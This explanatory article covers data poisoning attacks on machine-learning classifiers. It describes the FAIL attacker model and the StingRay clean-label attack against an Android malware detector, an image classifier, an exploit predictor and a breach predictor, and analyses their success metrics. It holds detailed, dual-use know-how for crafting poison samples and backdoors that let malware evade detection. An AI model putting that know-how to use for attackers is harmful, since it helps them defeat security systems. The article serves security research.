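# Generalised transferability in data poisoning attacks

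## Poisoning and what the attacker may not know

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker plants crafted examples, called poison samples, in a training set that someone else is collecting, so that the trained model makes errors the attacker has chosen. Attackers seldom know exactly how the target model works, so they usually build a stand-in, test their samples on it and hope that the effect carries over, a property researchers call transferability. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, widened the term to generalised transferability, the degree to which an attack still works when the attacker may not know some of the features, the learning algorithm or the training data, and may be unable to change every feature of a sample.

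### Classifiers, evasion and poisoning

A classifier is a function that takes a description of an object and returns a label. Suciu and colleagues rebuilt and attacked Drebin, a classifier that detects malicious Android apps. Drebin describes each app by 545,333 features. Each feature records whether the app has a certain property, such as a request for permission to write to the contacts list, a call to a function that switches on the wifi, or a particular web address in the code. An app is therefore represented as a string of 545,333 ones and zeros, or as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

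Drebin's data set contains 123,453 labelled apps, 5,560 of them malicious. The labels came from ten antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, and an app counted as malicious if at least two engines flagged it. The detector learns from some of these apps, the training set. Its learning algorithm, a linear support vector machine (SVM), gives each feature a weight. For a new app, the detector adds up the weights of the features present and classifies the app as malicious if the sum exceeds a threshold. The points where the sum equals the threshold form a flat surface, the decision boundary, and training chooses weights that put most of the labelled apps on the correct side. A neural network learns a curved boundary and derives its own features from raw data such as pixels, but it also classifies inputs by which side of the boundary they fall on.

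Suppose an attacker has written a malicious app that Drebin detects, and wants Drebin to classify it as benign. In an evasion attack, the attacker edits the app, perhaps by adding harmless-looking components, until its point crosses the detector's boundary, which stays fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker leaves the app unchanged and gets other apps into the detector's next training set. If enough of them resemble the malicious app and are labelled "benign", training shifts the boundary past it. Poisoning also suits an attacker who can't edit the target app, such as a developer who wants the detector to block a competitor's harmless product.

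Let S be the clean training set, A the learning algorithm and h = A(S) the resulting classifier. The attacker's target is an input t for which h(t) = malicious. The attacker adds a set P of poison samples to S, the victim trains h_P = A(S ∪ P), and the attack succeeds if h_P(t) = benign.

### Aims and labels

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies poisoning attacks largely by the damage the attacker intends. Availability poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. For example, the app's author might contaminate the training data until Drebin flagged thousands of ordinary apps and its owner switched it off. An owner who tracks accuracy will usually notice such an attack. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction for one or a few chosen targets and leaves the rest intact, so Drebin would pass the author's app but still catch other malware.

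A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. Here the malware author would plant training apps labelled "benign" that share an odd but harmless marker, such as a fragment of code that never runs. Any later malware with the same marker would then pass as benign. The author has to alter both the training data and the malware, and NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both.

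Any of these aims can be pursued through clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies samples but does not choose their labels, and each sample looks correctly labelled to whoever checks it. Malware detection fits this restriction because anyone can submit a file to a scanning service, but antivirus engines decide its label. An attacker who controlled the labels could submit copies of the malicious app marked "benign". Without that control, the attacker needs apps that the engines will label benign and that still pull the boundary towards the target. One method, used in Suciu and colleagues' StingRay attack, is to start from a base instance, an ordinary app of the desired class, and alter it slightly to resemble the target.

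### Surrogate models and a boundary that moves

An attacker has to test a set of poison samples to know whether it is good enough, but cannot access the victim's training process. The attacker therefore uses a surrogate model, which means collecting apps, training a private detector on them, adding the poison samples, training again and checking how the detector classifies the target. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, a 2014 study of a detector for malicious PDF files, Šrndić and Laskov explained that many learning methods rely on the same general statistical properties of the data, so a model of one kind can approximate a model of another. They added that the approximation depends critically on data. The surrogate's accuracy is therefore limited by how closely the attacker's data matches the victim's.

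Their attacks were evasion attacks, in which the attacker searches for an altered input t′, close to t, that a fixed classifier h will classify as benign. In poisoning, the attacker searches for a set P such that h_P(t) = benign, where h_P is the classifier produced by training on P. This nests one search inside another, because every change to P changes the weights that training will produce. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives this two-level structure as the reason poisoning attacks are harder to derive than evasion attacks. In poisoning, a wrong guess about the algorithm or the data distorts both the surrogate's starting boundary and how that boundary responds to the poison.

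Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that an evasion victim's boundary is unknown but fixed, whereas a poisoning victim's boundary forms only after the attack and is less predictable. Retraining can vary even when the attacker has full knowledge. Suciu and colleagues gave an attacker everything about an image classifier, but results on the attacker's copy and on the victim still differed because the software processed the training data in a varying order.

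The second consequence is that a poisoner may be unable to query the victim's model. An evasion attacker with access to a running model can submit inputs, record the outputs and train a surrogate model to imitate them. Zhu and colleagues hold that a poisoner cannot depend on such access and must make samples that work on models in general. This assumption will not hold everywhere. If a detector's owner retrains it every month, a poisoner may well be able to query last month's version and use the outputs to help guess the next one. Zhu and colleagues point out that, where the assumption does hold, samples not tailored to a particular model can compromise every victim who collects them from the web.

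### Partial knowledge in the first attacks

Researchers studied poisoning with incomplete information before they had a vocabulary for it. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated computer worm signatures, and the next landmark to 2008, when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked the spam filter SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes learned from a user's past email to sort new messages into spam, legitimate mail and "unsure". The paper assumed that an attacker could send messages on which the filter would later train, but that those messages would always be labelled "spam" and that the attacker could not write their headers freely.

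Their focused attack targeted a single legitimate email that the victim had not yet received. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a client sends the client junk mail full of words that the bid will probably contain, such as the rival's name and products. The filter learns to associate those words with spam. The contractor has to guess the bid's wording, so Nelson and colleagues varied the probability of guessing each word. They drew 20 target emails at random and sent 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the filter classified 60% of the targets differently, including moves from legitimate to "unsure".

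The filter's design largely explains why the attack worked even with incomplete knowledge. SpamBayes scored each word separately, so a correct guess raised that word's score whatever else the attacker had missed, and the scores of missed words fell only slightly. In a model whose features interact, a correct guess may not have the intended effect if the attacker has missed other features.

An attacker with no information about a particular email could still send a whole English dictionary. When the attacker controlled about 1% of the training messages, this availability attack made the filter useless to most users. That percentage somewhat understates the attack's size because the messages were very long. At 2% of messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as the rest of the training data.

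Later writers have classified this work in ways that do not quite fit. The focused attacker has to guess at the target email, but NIST describes the 2008 attacks as white-box, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the system. The attack messages were real spam and were correctly labelled as spam, but Suciu and colleagues list the work among attacks that require control of the labels. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) credits Nelson and Biggio, each with colleagues, with bringing surrogates into data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov did assume that the attacker knows the training data, but they called this assumption generally unrealistic and suggested that a real attacker could use a surrogate set from the same distribution.

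### The four dimensions of FAIL

"Black-box" is the usual term for an attacker with little or no knowledge, but its meaning varies, while that of "white-box" is fairly stable. NIST's black-box attacker can query the model but knows nothing else about how its owner trained it. The black-box attacker of Demontis and colleagues cannot query the model but does know the features. Suciu and colleagues found the same inconsistency in earlier work, where one black-box attacker had the complete feature representation and another had only the raw files. A success rate against "a black-box victim" is therefore hard to interpret or to compare with another.

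The FAIL model replaces the single word with four separate settings: Features, Algorithm, Instances and Leverage. For an input with features x₁ to xₙ, Suciu and colleagues define:

| Dimension | Formal element | Questions to ask about a real system | The Android example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature knowledge | R, the subset of features that the attacker can read | Which features could the owner keep secret? Could the attacker obtain their exact values? | Features from analysis of the program code may be proprietary |
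| Algorithm knowledge | A′, the algorithm that the attacker uses to craft poison samples | Does the attacker know the class of algorithm, the training procedure, the parameters? | A linear SVM is easy to guess; its parameters are not |
| Instance knowledge | S′, the labelled training instances available to the attacker | Does the attacker have all of the training set, or part of it? Is that enough to train a robust classifier? | Drebin's data set is public |
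| Leverage | W, the subset of features that the attacker can modify | Which features can the attacker change, and with what side effects? | Permissions are easy to add; code features are harder to alter |

An attacker with full knowledge and leverage has A′ = A, S′ = S, and all n features in both R and W. An attacker who lacks any of these trains a surrogate h′ = A′(S′) that takes only the features in R as input, and crafts P by changing only features in W. The victim then trains with its own algorithm, on its own data and with all of its features. Generalised transferability is the success of P under those conditions. The older notion of transferability, as most researchers had tested it, covered the case in which A′ differs from A and everything else matches.

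The first three dimensions affect how well the attacker can predict what the poison samples will do. If features are missing or the algorithm is wrong, the surrogate only approximates the victim, and the attacker misjudges the samples' effect. If instances are missing, the surrogate has gaps in regions that the victim's data fill, and a poison sample that exploits such a gap will look stronger than it is. Leverage limits what the attacker can change. An attacker who knows everything but can modify only a few features predicts the outcome correctly but may not be able to achieve the intended one, because the unmodified features can cancel the effect of the modified ones. The attacker may then need more poison samples to move the boundary as far.

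Knowing about a feature and being able to change it are also separate abilities. An attacker might accidentally change a feature that Drebin's owner keeps secret, and may be unable to change one that is visible. Suciu and colleagues give the example of a system that uses Twitter traffic to predict which software flaws criminals will exploit. An attacker who posts tweets to shift the frequency of certain words also raises the number of tweets, which is another feature. The system also uses entries in public vulnerability databases, which the attacker cannot change.

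Suciu and colleagues treat the number of poison samples, the acceptable damage to overall accuracy and the need to evade defences as constraints on the attack, separate from the FAIL model's four dimensions. Two experiments with identical FAIL settings can therefore have very different success rates if one allows ten poison samples and the other four hundred.

They also applied the scheme to nine earlier attacks and recorded which dimensions each study had tested. By their count, seven had tested the effect of the algorithm, four the effect of training instances, three limited leverage, and only two limited feature knowledge. The tally comes from the model's own designers, and some entries involve judgement, but the imbalance is large. This matters because security companies often publish their algorithms and hide some of their features, while researchers had mostly examined the reverse case.

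### Two neighbouring schemes

Šrndić and Laskov proposed a predecessor to these dimensions, which rated an evader's knowledge of the feature set (F), the training data (T) and the classifier (C) as high or low. Of the eight resulting scenarios, they tested the four with high feature knowledge and left the others for future work, since they knew of no technique for an attacker who lacked the features. High knowledge did not have to be complete. PDFrate, the online service they attacked, used 202 features, of which its designers had documented 135.

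Šrndić and Laskov put both the ability to read features and the ability to modify them, or leverage, under the heading F. Suciu and colleagues say that the scheme omits leverage. It has no separate axis for leverage, but the experiments did limit which features the attacker could modify. The weakest attacker in the PDF study could freely modify about a sixth of the features and could only increase another sixth. Even so, the median maliciousness score fell from almost 100% to about 33%. An attacker who also knew the classifier type and had the training data lowered it only a little further, to about 28%. The study could not show how the result would change with less leverage and the same knowledge, or the reverse. FAIL separates leverage from knowledge so that each can be varied alone, and Suciu and colleagues also extended the analysis from evasion to poisoning.

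In the same year as the FAIL paper, Demontis and colleagues represented the attacker's knowledge as a tuple κ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the feature set, f the learning algorithm with its objective, and w the parameters after training. A hat marks a component that the attacker has to approximate, so their black-box attacker is κ̂ = (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). X has no hat because their attacker always knows the features, which for images means knowing that the input consists of pixels. They treat the parameters w as a separate component, while FAIL includes them under Algorithm.

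The tuple omits leverage because Demontis and colleagues treat it as part of the attacker's capability. They define Φ(x), the set of permitted modifications of a sample x, and set lower and upper bounds on each feature. Setting both bounds to a feature's present value makes that feature read-only. Their framework can therefore express every leverage limit that FAIL can, and the two differ in what the researchers varied. Demontis and colleagues held feature knowledge constant and studied why samples transfer between models, which they traced partly to how well the models' gradients align. Suciu and colleagues varied features and leverage and measured what the attacker lost. NIST now cites their paper as a framework for "gray-box" attacks, those between full knowledge and none.

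### Measuring damage and success

A targeted poisoner wants the classifier to mislabel the target without affecting its other results. Suciu and colleagues measure this side effect with the performance drop ratio (PDR), the performance of the poisoned classifier divided by that of the clean one. If a detector scores 0.94 before poisoning and 0.93 after it, the PDR is 0.93 / 0.94, or about 0.99. A PDR of 1.00 means no visible damage, and it can be slightly higher if the extra data happen to improve performance.

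"Performance" means accuracy when the classes are of similar size. Fewer than 5% of the apps in Drebin's data are malicious, so a detector that passed every app would be more than 95% accurate. For such data, "performance" means the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags).

A fixed minimum PDR allows a larger absolute drop when the classifier makes few errors. With a minimum of 0.95, a classifier that scores 0.99 may lose about 0.05, while one that scores 0.60 may lose only 0.03. This contradicts Suciu and colleagues, who say the ratio reflects that an attacker must keep the drop smaller when the classifier makes few errors. The PDR is best read as a plain measure of average damage, so it can stay near 1.00 even when performance falls sharply on a small group of inputs similar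 to the target.

Measuring success requires three figures because an attacker with a surrogate uses it to decide which attacks are worth launching. Suppose an attacker plans 100 attacks, each with its own target. The attacker launches the 60 that succeed on the surrogate and drops the other 40. Of the 60 launched, 45 also succeed on the victim. Of the 40 dropped, 10 would have succeeded on the victim.

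| Rate | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived success | Attacks that succeed on the surrogate | 60% |
| Actual success | Attacks that succeed on the victim when the attacker launches only those that worked on the surrogate | 45% |
| Potential success | Attacks that succeed on the victim when the attacker launches all of them | 45 + 10 = 55% |

The 45% figure assumes a particular denominator. As a share of the attacks launched, actual success would be 45 out of 60, or 75%. Suciu and colleagues do not say which denominator they use, and the definition in their conference slides, the percentage of attacks "that are successful on the victim", is consistent with both.

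The published results suggest that actual success is a share of all attempts, not just of launched attacks. The poisoning tables contain 22 rows, 11 for an image classifier and 11 for Drebin, and in every row actual success is no higher than either perceived or potential success. This must happen if all three rates are shares of all attempts, because the attacks that count towards actual success are then a subset of those that count towards each of the others. It would be an odd coincidence if actual success were a share of launched attacks only. The row for the fully informed attacker on Drebin is even stronger evidence, with all three rates at 50%. That attacker's surrogate is a copy of the victim, so practically every launched attack should succeed, and a share of launched attacks would be near 100%.

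This reading is still an inference, but if it is right, two more quantities can be calculated from the tables. Dividing actual success by perceived success gives the proportion of launched attacks that transferred, which is 75% in the invented example. Subtracting actual success from potential success gives the attacks that would have worked but that the attacker abandoned because of the surrogate's results, which are 10% of the total in that example.

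## How StingRay builds poison samples from partial knowledge

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) describe the StingRay poisoning attack in *Technical Report*, the longer version of their FAIL paper. They wanted one procedure that could run under any FAIL setting and against different kinds of classifier.

Because the attacker can't choose labels, submitting the target itself is useless. Benign apps that closely imitate the target would move the boundary, but they may get the wrong label or stand out as outliers, and they can move the boundary past many other apps. In their conference talk, Suciu and colleagues called this the "poisoner's dilemma". StingRay avoids it by relying on the combined effect of many weak samples, each only slightly different from a genuine training sample.

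### The algorithm step by step

The attacker chooses the label y_d that they want the victim's model to give the target t, and trains the surrogate h′ = A′(S′) on the available samples S′. The set of poison samples P starts empty, and the attacker fills it by repeating a short loop.

At the start of each round, the attacker shuffles S′ and takes as the base instance the first sample x_b that already has the label y_d and lies within a chosen distance of the target, D(t, x_b) < τ_D. Whoever labels the data, such as VirusTotal for Drebin or human annotators for photographs, has already given x_b the label the attacker wants, so they will probably label a slightly altered copy the same way. A good base can also make up for missing leverage, as Suciu and colleagues pointed out in their talk. For example, an attacker who can't insert a call to the wifi function into a program may find a harmless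 app that already contains one.

More recent work casts doubt on the assumption that the attacker cannot influence labels. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed a few bytes of malicious files so that antivirus engines classified them as benign, while the features that detectors learn from barely changed. Detectors trained on such files misclassified most of the chosen targets. This attack comes close to submitting the target itself with a false label.

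Next, the attacker alters the base by picking a few of the modifiable features W at random and giving them the target's values, which produces a poison sample x_c. The attacker limits the average resemblance between the poison samples and the target, s̄ = (1/|P|) Σ s(x_c, t), where s is a similarity measure such as the number of copied features. Closer resemblance makes each sample stronger, so the attack needs fewer of them, but it also makes the samples more conspicuous and the labeller more likely to give them the target's true label. Because the features are chosen at random, different samples carry different features of the target, and together they teach the model to associate all of those features with y_d.

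The attacker then estimates the new sample's negative impact, NI, and keeps the sample only if NI < τ_NI. This filter is meant to help the attack evade defences that test training samples one at a time and reject the harmful ones. Suciu and colleagues describe NI in one passage as the change in the classifier's loss, a measure of its errors, when the sample joins the training data, and in the appendix as the sample's effect on the prediction for the target. Filtering on overall loss removes samples that do visible damage, which may weaken the attack only slightly, while filtering on the target's prediction removes the samples that contribute most to the attack's success. Calculating NI exactly would require retraining for every candidate, so the researchers trained classifiers on small subsets of the data and tested the samples in batches.

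Each accepted sample joins P, and the attacker retrains the surrogate on S′ ∪ P. The loop ends when P has more than N_min samples and the surrogate gives the target the label y_d, or when P exceeds N_max. N_min makes the attacker continue past the first success, so that the attack can still work if the victim discards some of the poison. N_max is the attacker's budget, which is limited because fake accounts cost money and a large share of poison attracts suspicion. In the published pseudocode, only accepted samples count towards N_max, so the loop could run forever if the filter is strict. A working version presumably also limits the number of attempts.

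Finally, the attacker checks for collateral damage by calculating the PDR on the surrogate. The attacker abandons the attack if the PDR is below a threshold τ_PDR, or if the target still has its old label. (The paper's list of constraints reverses the inequality, giving PDR < τ_PDR. The pseudocode is right, because a lower PDR means more damage.) Only a fully informed attacker can calculate the victim's real PDR, and anyone else has to rely on the surrogate's. An attacker who gives up at this point launches no attack, which accounts for the gap between actual and potential success.

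The attacker could also submit the finished samples to the labeller and drop any that get the wrong label. Suciu and colleagues assume the attacker skips this check and releases all the samples, although in a separate trial most of their crafted apps kept a benign label on VirusTotal.

### Malware: many small changes to a linear model

In the attack on Drebin, the targets were malicious apps that the detector had caught, and the bases were benign apps. The distance between two apps was the number of features in which they differed. StingRay added about ten of the target's features to each poison app, and the victim then trained from scratch on the original and poison apps.

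The copied features need not be suspicious. In Suciu and colleagues' example, the target can switch on the wifi and can read and write the contacts list. The poison app shares the target's permission to read contacts but lacks the more suspicious permission to write them, so the antivirus engines are likely to classify it as benign.

The mathematics of the linear SVM explains why such weak samples add up. Training produces a list of weights

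w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the i-th training app, yᵢ is +1 if it is malicious and −1 if it is benign, and αᵢ is a number between 0 and a fixed limit C. For apps that are safely on the correct side of the boundary, αᵢ is zero. For apps that are close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it, αᵢ is positive. Since every feature is a one or a zero, a benign poison app with αᵢ = 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from the weight of every feature it contains. The target's score therefore falls a little with each poison app that shares some of its features.

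If the target has 50 features and the attacker adds 77 poison apps with ten copied features each, the 770 copies average about 15 per target feature. Their effects do not simply add up, because training also readjusts the α values of all the other apps, and genuine malware with the same features pulls those features' weights back up. The limit C also caps the influence of any single app, so a target with a very high score may need a great many poison apps.

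When the attacker had full knowledge, StingRay succeeded in 50% of 1,717 attacks on Drebin. It used 77 poison apps on average, about 0.1% of the training set, with a PDR of 0.99. Most of the failed attacks reached the limit of 425 apps, so the average of 77 can only describe the successful ones. Suciu and colleagues suspect that some targets are too far from the boundary to reach, but they did not determine the cause.

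### Images: distance in a hidden layer

The pixel-level distance between two images is a poor guide to how a neural network will treat them. Images that look the same to a person can produce very different values inside the network, which makes evasion attacks on images possible. StingRay uses the same weakness to build poison samples.

Suciu and colleagues attacked a network with four convolutional layers that they had built for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 78% of images correctly. Suppose an attacker wants it to classify a dog picture t as a cat. Let Hᵢ(x) be the values that layer i computes from image x. The attacker selects cat pictures that are close to the dog in layer i, then changes some of their pixels to make the distance ‖Hᵢ(t) − Hᵢ(x)‖ as small as possible. A person still sees a cat, but the later layers receive values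 similar to those for the dog. When the network trains on this picture with the label "cat", the boundary between the two classes shifts towards the dog. Later researchers developed a family of attacks based on such feature collisions.

To choose the pixels, Suciu and colleagues adapted an evasion method called JSMA, which calculates how strongly each pixel affects the network's score for a class. They replaced the class score with the distance to one particular image:

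S_t(x)[j] = ∂‖Hᵢ(t) − Hᵢ(x)‖₂ / ∂xⱼ.

This is the rate at which the distance changes as pixel j changes. The attacker alters the pixels that bring x towards the target fastest.

The choice of layer affects transferability because early layers detect general patterns that other networks also learn, while the features in later layers are more specific to one network. Samples built on an early layer should therefore transfer better from the surrogate to other networks, but they need larger changes to the image than samples built on a later layer. Suciu and colleagues chose the third hidden layer based on earlier research into which layers carry over between networks. All their reported image results use that layer, so they did not measure the trade-off themselves.

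Suciu and colleagues limited the changes to 3.5% of each image, or fewer than 110 pixels. Those two figures agree only if "pixel" means one of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels of three values each. The claim that people would still label the images correctly rests on another group's user study, in which people could identify images with up to 14% of their pixels altered. Suciu and colleagues turned this into a limit on the largest change to any one pixel, which is a different quantity from the share of pixels changed. People would probably still label the images correctly under the 3.5% limit, but there is less evidence for this than for the labels of the Android apps.

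With full knowledge, the attack succeeded on 70% of 100 targets with about 16 poison images each. Two choices in the experiment made success easier. The desired label was always the surrogate's second guess for the target, so the attacker never had to cause an unlikely error, such as classifying a dog as a ship. Suciu and colleagues also introduced the poison after the network had finished its normal training. They updated the network with batches of 32 images, of which 4, 16 or all 32 were poison, and kept the mix that worked best. Sixteen images are 0.03% of the 50,000 in the training set, but they made up at least an eighth of each batch that contained them. An attacker who can only add pictures to a large public collection cannot control when the network will see them or what else will be in the batch.

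The image attack also did the most collateral damage, with a PDR of 0.97. For a network that is right 78% of the time, this is a loss of about 2.3 percentage points, or 230 extra errors in 10,000 images. Suciu and colleagues traced the errors to images similar to the target, which the poisoned network also placed in the attacker's class. They expected that using a different layer or limit on pixel changes would make the poison more specific to one image but require more samples.

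### Exploits and breaches: altering existing records

An attacker can upload a new app or photograph but cannot create the records that the remaining two systems learn from. To poison those systems, the attacker has to change the features of records already in the training set.

One target is a linear SVM that uses Twitter to predict which software flaws criminals will exploit. It has 72 features, some taken from tweets and others from public databases of flaws. Its training and test data cover 4,140 flaws, 268 of which have a public exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw). The attacker has written an exploit and wants to stop the system from warning potential victims. Such warnings can be valuable. *Data-Driven Techniques for Vulnerability Assessments* (Suciu, 2021) describes a social media detector that found active exploits a median of five days before a commercial intrusion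 prevention product did.

To suppress the prediction, the attacker looks for flaws that resemble the target, perhaps in the same product, but have no known exploit and few tweets. Fake or stolen accounts then tweat about those flaws using the words that people normally use about the target. After retraining, the model associates these words with flaws that nobody will exploit. The tweets don't have to make sense, because the model only counts single words. They also don't change the labels, which depend on whether an exploit exists. But the attacker can't stop other users from tweeting about the new exploit.

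With full knowledge of the system and permission to alter up to 20 records, the attack succeeded in only 6% of 1,932 simulated attempts. Successful attempts altered seven records on average, and the PDR was 1.00. Suciu and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the database features, which the attacker can't change. If the data contain no flaws similar to the target, the attacker has to make up the difference through tweets alone and reaches the 20-record limit before succeeding. The 6% therefore reflects both the attacker's limited control over the features and the small budget, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Since the PDR shows no visible damage, a larger budget might have raised the success rate without alerting the victim.

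The data breach predictor is a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote. It uses 74 features of an organisation's network, such as badly configured servers and blacklisted internet addresses, to predict whether the organisation will suffer a breach. The labels come from Verizon's annual breach reports, and 382 of the 2,292 organisations in the data had been breached. The attacker plans to hack a particular organisation and expects its addresses to end up on blacklists. To stop the predictor from flagging that organisation, the attacker first gets the addresses of other, unbreached organisations blacklisted, so that the forest learns to give blacklisting less weight.

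Suciu and colleagues simulated this in two scenarios. In one, the attacker has compromised a blacklist and can change the entries of many organisations on it. In the other, the attacker has broken into a few organisations and uses their servers for spam or attacks, which damages their reputation on every blacklist. The overall success rate was 34%, with an average of 18 altered records and a PDR of 0.98. The rate was 5% in the scenario with limited leverage and 63% in the other. The overall rate is exactly halfway between these, which suggests that each scenario made up half of the 2,002 attacks.

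The limited scenario is presumably the one with a single blacklist, since it gives access to fewer features. If so, the successful version of the attack is also harder to carry out, because the attacker has to break into several organisations without anyone reporting it. A reported breach would change the organisations' labels and spoil the poison. Suciu and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker would need extra capabilities to stay hidden, but their simulation assumed that the labels would not change.

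### How practical the attack is

| Application | Victim model | Maximum poison samples | Average used | Share of training set | Success | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Neural network | 64 | 16 | 0.03% | 70% | 0.97 |
| Malware | Linear SVM | 425 | 77 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.99 |
| Exploits | Linear SVM | 20 | 7 | 0.3% | 6% | 1.00 |
| Breaches | Random forest | 50 | 18 | 1.6% | 34% | 0.98 |

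These results are for the white-box attacker. Suciu and colleagues present them as an upper bound, reasoning that an attacker who knows less will usually do no better. But the bound applies only to the budgets in the table, which differ widely between applications.

Counting attacks also overestimates the evidence. The exploit predictor's test set can contain only about 107 flaws with a known exploit, so the experiments must have reused targets or drawn the test set several times to reach 1,932 attacks. The same applies to the breach predictor, whose test set has about 190 breached organisations.

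For images and malware, the success rates and PDRs match those from separate experiments in which Suciu and colleagues switched off the negative-impact filter. The count of 77 malware samples also matches, and 16 is the median number of images in those experiments, with a mean of 18. If the table reuses those runs, the 70% and 50% success rates are for StingRay without one of its protections against detection, and the full attack might do somewhat worse.

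StingRay's success ranged from 50% to 70% where the attacker could alter most of the relevant features, but fell to 6% and 5% in the two cases where the application restricted what the attacker could change. These low rates contradict Suciu and colleagues' claim that StingRay is "practical" against all four applications, "even with limited degrees of leverage", though the claim is easier to defend for the cases with higher rates.

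An attack with a low success rate can still be useful. An attacker with an accurate surrogate learns in advance which attempts will fail and can skip them, so the 6% measures how often an opportunity exists. Someone with 20 different exploits to protect might expect to find one that StingRay could hide, but an attacker with a single exploit would almost certainly have to give up. The experiments support the narrower claim that an attacker can sometimes poison each of these systems without choosing any labels.

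The 50% success rate for Drebin assumes the attacker can change any feature of an app. Suciu and colleagues warned in their talk that this assumption overestimates practical success by 36%. The rate fell from 50% to 32% when the attacker could edit only the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components.

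## Experiments that took away the attacker's knowledge one part at a time

Suciu and colleagues repeated the StingRay attacks on images and Drebin with weaker attackers, usually limiting one FAIL component at a time. They tested eleven settings for each application, running 100 attacks per setting on images and 1,717 on Drebin. The image attack kept most of its success in every setting. The Drebin attack almost stopped working when the attacker did not know some of the features.

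### The eleven settings

To hide features from the image attacker, the researchers cropped a border of three or six pixels from every picture. The attacker trained the surrogate and built the poison samples on the cropped pictures, and the border was restored before the samples reached the victim. On Drebin, the attacker's surrogate used only 20% or 60% of the features.

An image attacker who did not know the algorithm used a network with one hidden layer fewer than the victim's, or with half as many neurons in its fully connected layers. The equivalent Drebin attacker trained either a linear model with a different method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), or an SVM with default settings instead of Drebin's. Attackers with limited instances had fewer of the victim's training samples, or samples that the victim did not have. When leverage was limited, the image attacker's changes near the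 edge of an image were discarded, and the Drebin attacker could edit only an app's manifest, the source of about 40% of Drebin's features.

The success figures below are perceived, actual and potential success, in per cent. "Transferred" is actual success divided by perceived success. This ratio is probably the share of launched attacks that worked on the victim.

| Limit | Image attacker | Success | Transferred | Drebin attacker | Success | Transferred |
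|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full knowledge | 78/70/74 | 90% | Full knowledge | 50/50/50 | 100% |
| Features | Sees 39% of each image | 87/63/67 | 72% | Knows 20% of features | 79/3/5 | 4% |
| Features | Sees 66% of each image | 84/71/74 | 85% | Knows 60% of features | 77/12/13 | 16% |
| Algorithm | Shallower network | 83/65/68 | 78% | Linear model, SGD | 42/33/42 | 79% |
| Algorithm | Narrower network | 75/67/72 | 89% | SVM, default settings | 38/35/48 | 92% |
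| Instances | 35,000 of the victim's 50,000 images | 73/68/76 | 93% | 8,514 of the victim's 85,148 apps | 69/27/27 | 39% |
| Instances | 45,000 images, some not the victim's | 82/69/74 | 84% | 8,514 other apps | 53/21/24 | 40% |
| Instances | 50,000 images, some not the victim's | 70/62/68 | 89% | 43,865 other apps | 36/29/39 | 81% |
| Leverage | Can change 25% of each image | 80/70/72 | 88% | Manifest only, 851 apps known | 73/12/13 | 16% |
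| Leverage | Can change 50% | 80/71/76 | 89% | Manifest only, 8,514 apps known | 49/16/17 | 33% |
| Leverage | Can change 75% | 83/78/79 | 94% | Manifest only, all apps known | 32/32/32 | 100% |

The 39% and 66% in the image rows are the share of features that the attacker could see, although Suciu and colleagues describe them as the share that the attacker did not know. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. Removing a frame six pixels wide leaves 20 × 20 = 400 of them, or 39%, and removing a frame three pixels wide leaves 26 × 26 = 676, or 66%.

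### Hidden features on Drebin

When the attacker knew 20% of Drebin's features, 79% of the attacks succeeded on the surrogate, but only 3% also succeeded on the victim. The attacker launched only the attacks that had worked on the surrogate, so one launched attack in 26 succeeded. With 60% of the features, about one in six did. The image attacker who saw 39% of each picture did far better, with 63 of every 87 launched attacks succeeding. Launching every attack would barely have helped on Drebin, where the success rate would have been 5% with 20% of the features and 13% with 60%.

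An attacker who lacks features would find it hard to notice that the surrogate is a poor copy of the victim, because the PDR on the surrogate was 0.99, which is what the attacker would hope to see. A lower PDR would warn an attacker who lacks training data. It was 0.67 on the surrogate with 1% of the victim's apps and 0.90 with 10%, although the victim's own performance hardly changed. StingRay's check for collateral damage could stop such an attacker from launching an attack that would fail, but it does not help when features are hidden from the attacker.

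On Drebin, high success on the surrogate went with poor transfer to the real detector. Among the ten limited attackers, the six with the highest perceived success (49% to 79%) transferred at most 40% of the attacks they launched, while the four with the lowest (32% to 42%) transferred at least 79%. A surrogate that lacks features or data is easier to poison than the real detector, so the attacker launches attacks that will fail. If the surrogate is harder to poison, the attacker abandons attacks that would have worked. The attacker with the default SVM settings perceived 38% success and abandoned many such attacks. If that attacker had launched every attack, 48% would have succeeded, nearly as many as with full knowledge.

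Part of the drop in success may come from StingRay's stopping rule. The attacker adds poison apps only until the surrogate misclassifies the target, and an inaccurate surrogate can do so before the victim's model would. The attacker who knew 60% of the features used an average of 51 apps in successful attacks, out of a permitted 425. Suciu and colleagues did not test an attacker who distrusted the surrogate and submitted all 425. Such an attacker might succeed more often than the 3% and 12% they reported.

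Hiding a feature also limits what an attacker can change, because they can't deliberately copy a feature they can't see. This probably accounts for only part of the drop in the attack's success. The manifest-only attacker could change about 40% of the features and succeeded 32% of the time, while the attacker who knew 60% of the features succeeded only 12% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of features differ in kind as well as number, and the paper does not explain how the researchers chose which features to hide.

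### Chance and easy targets in the image results

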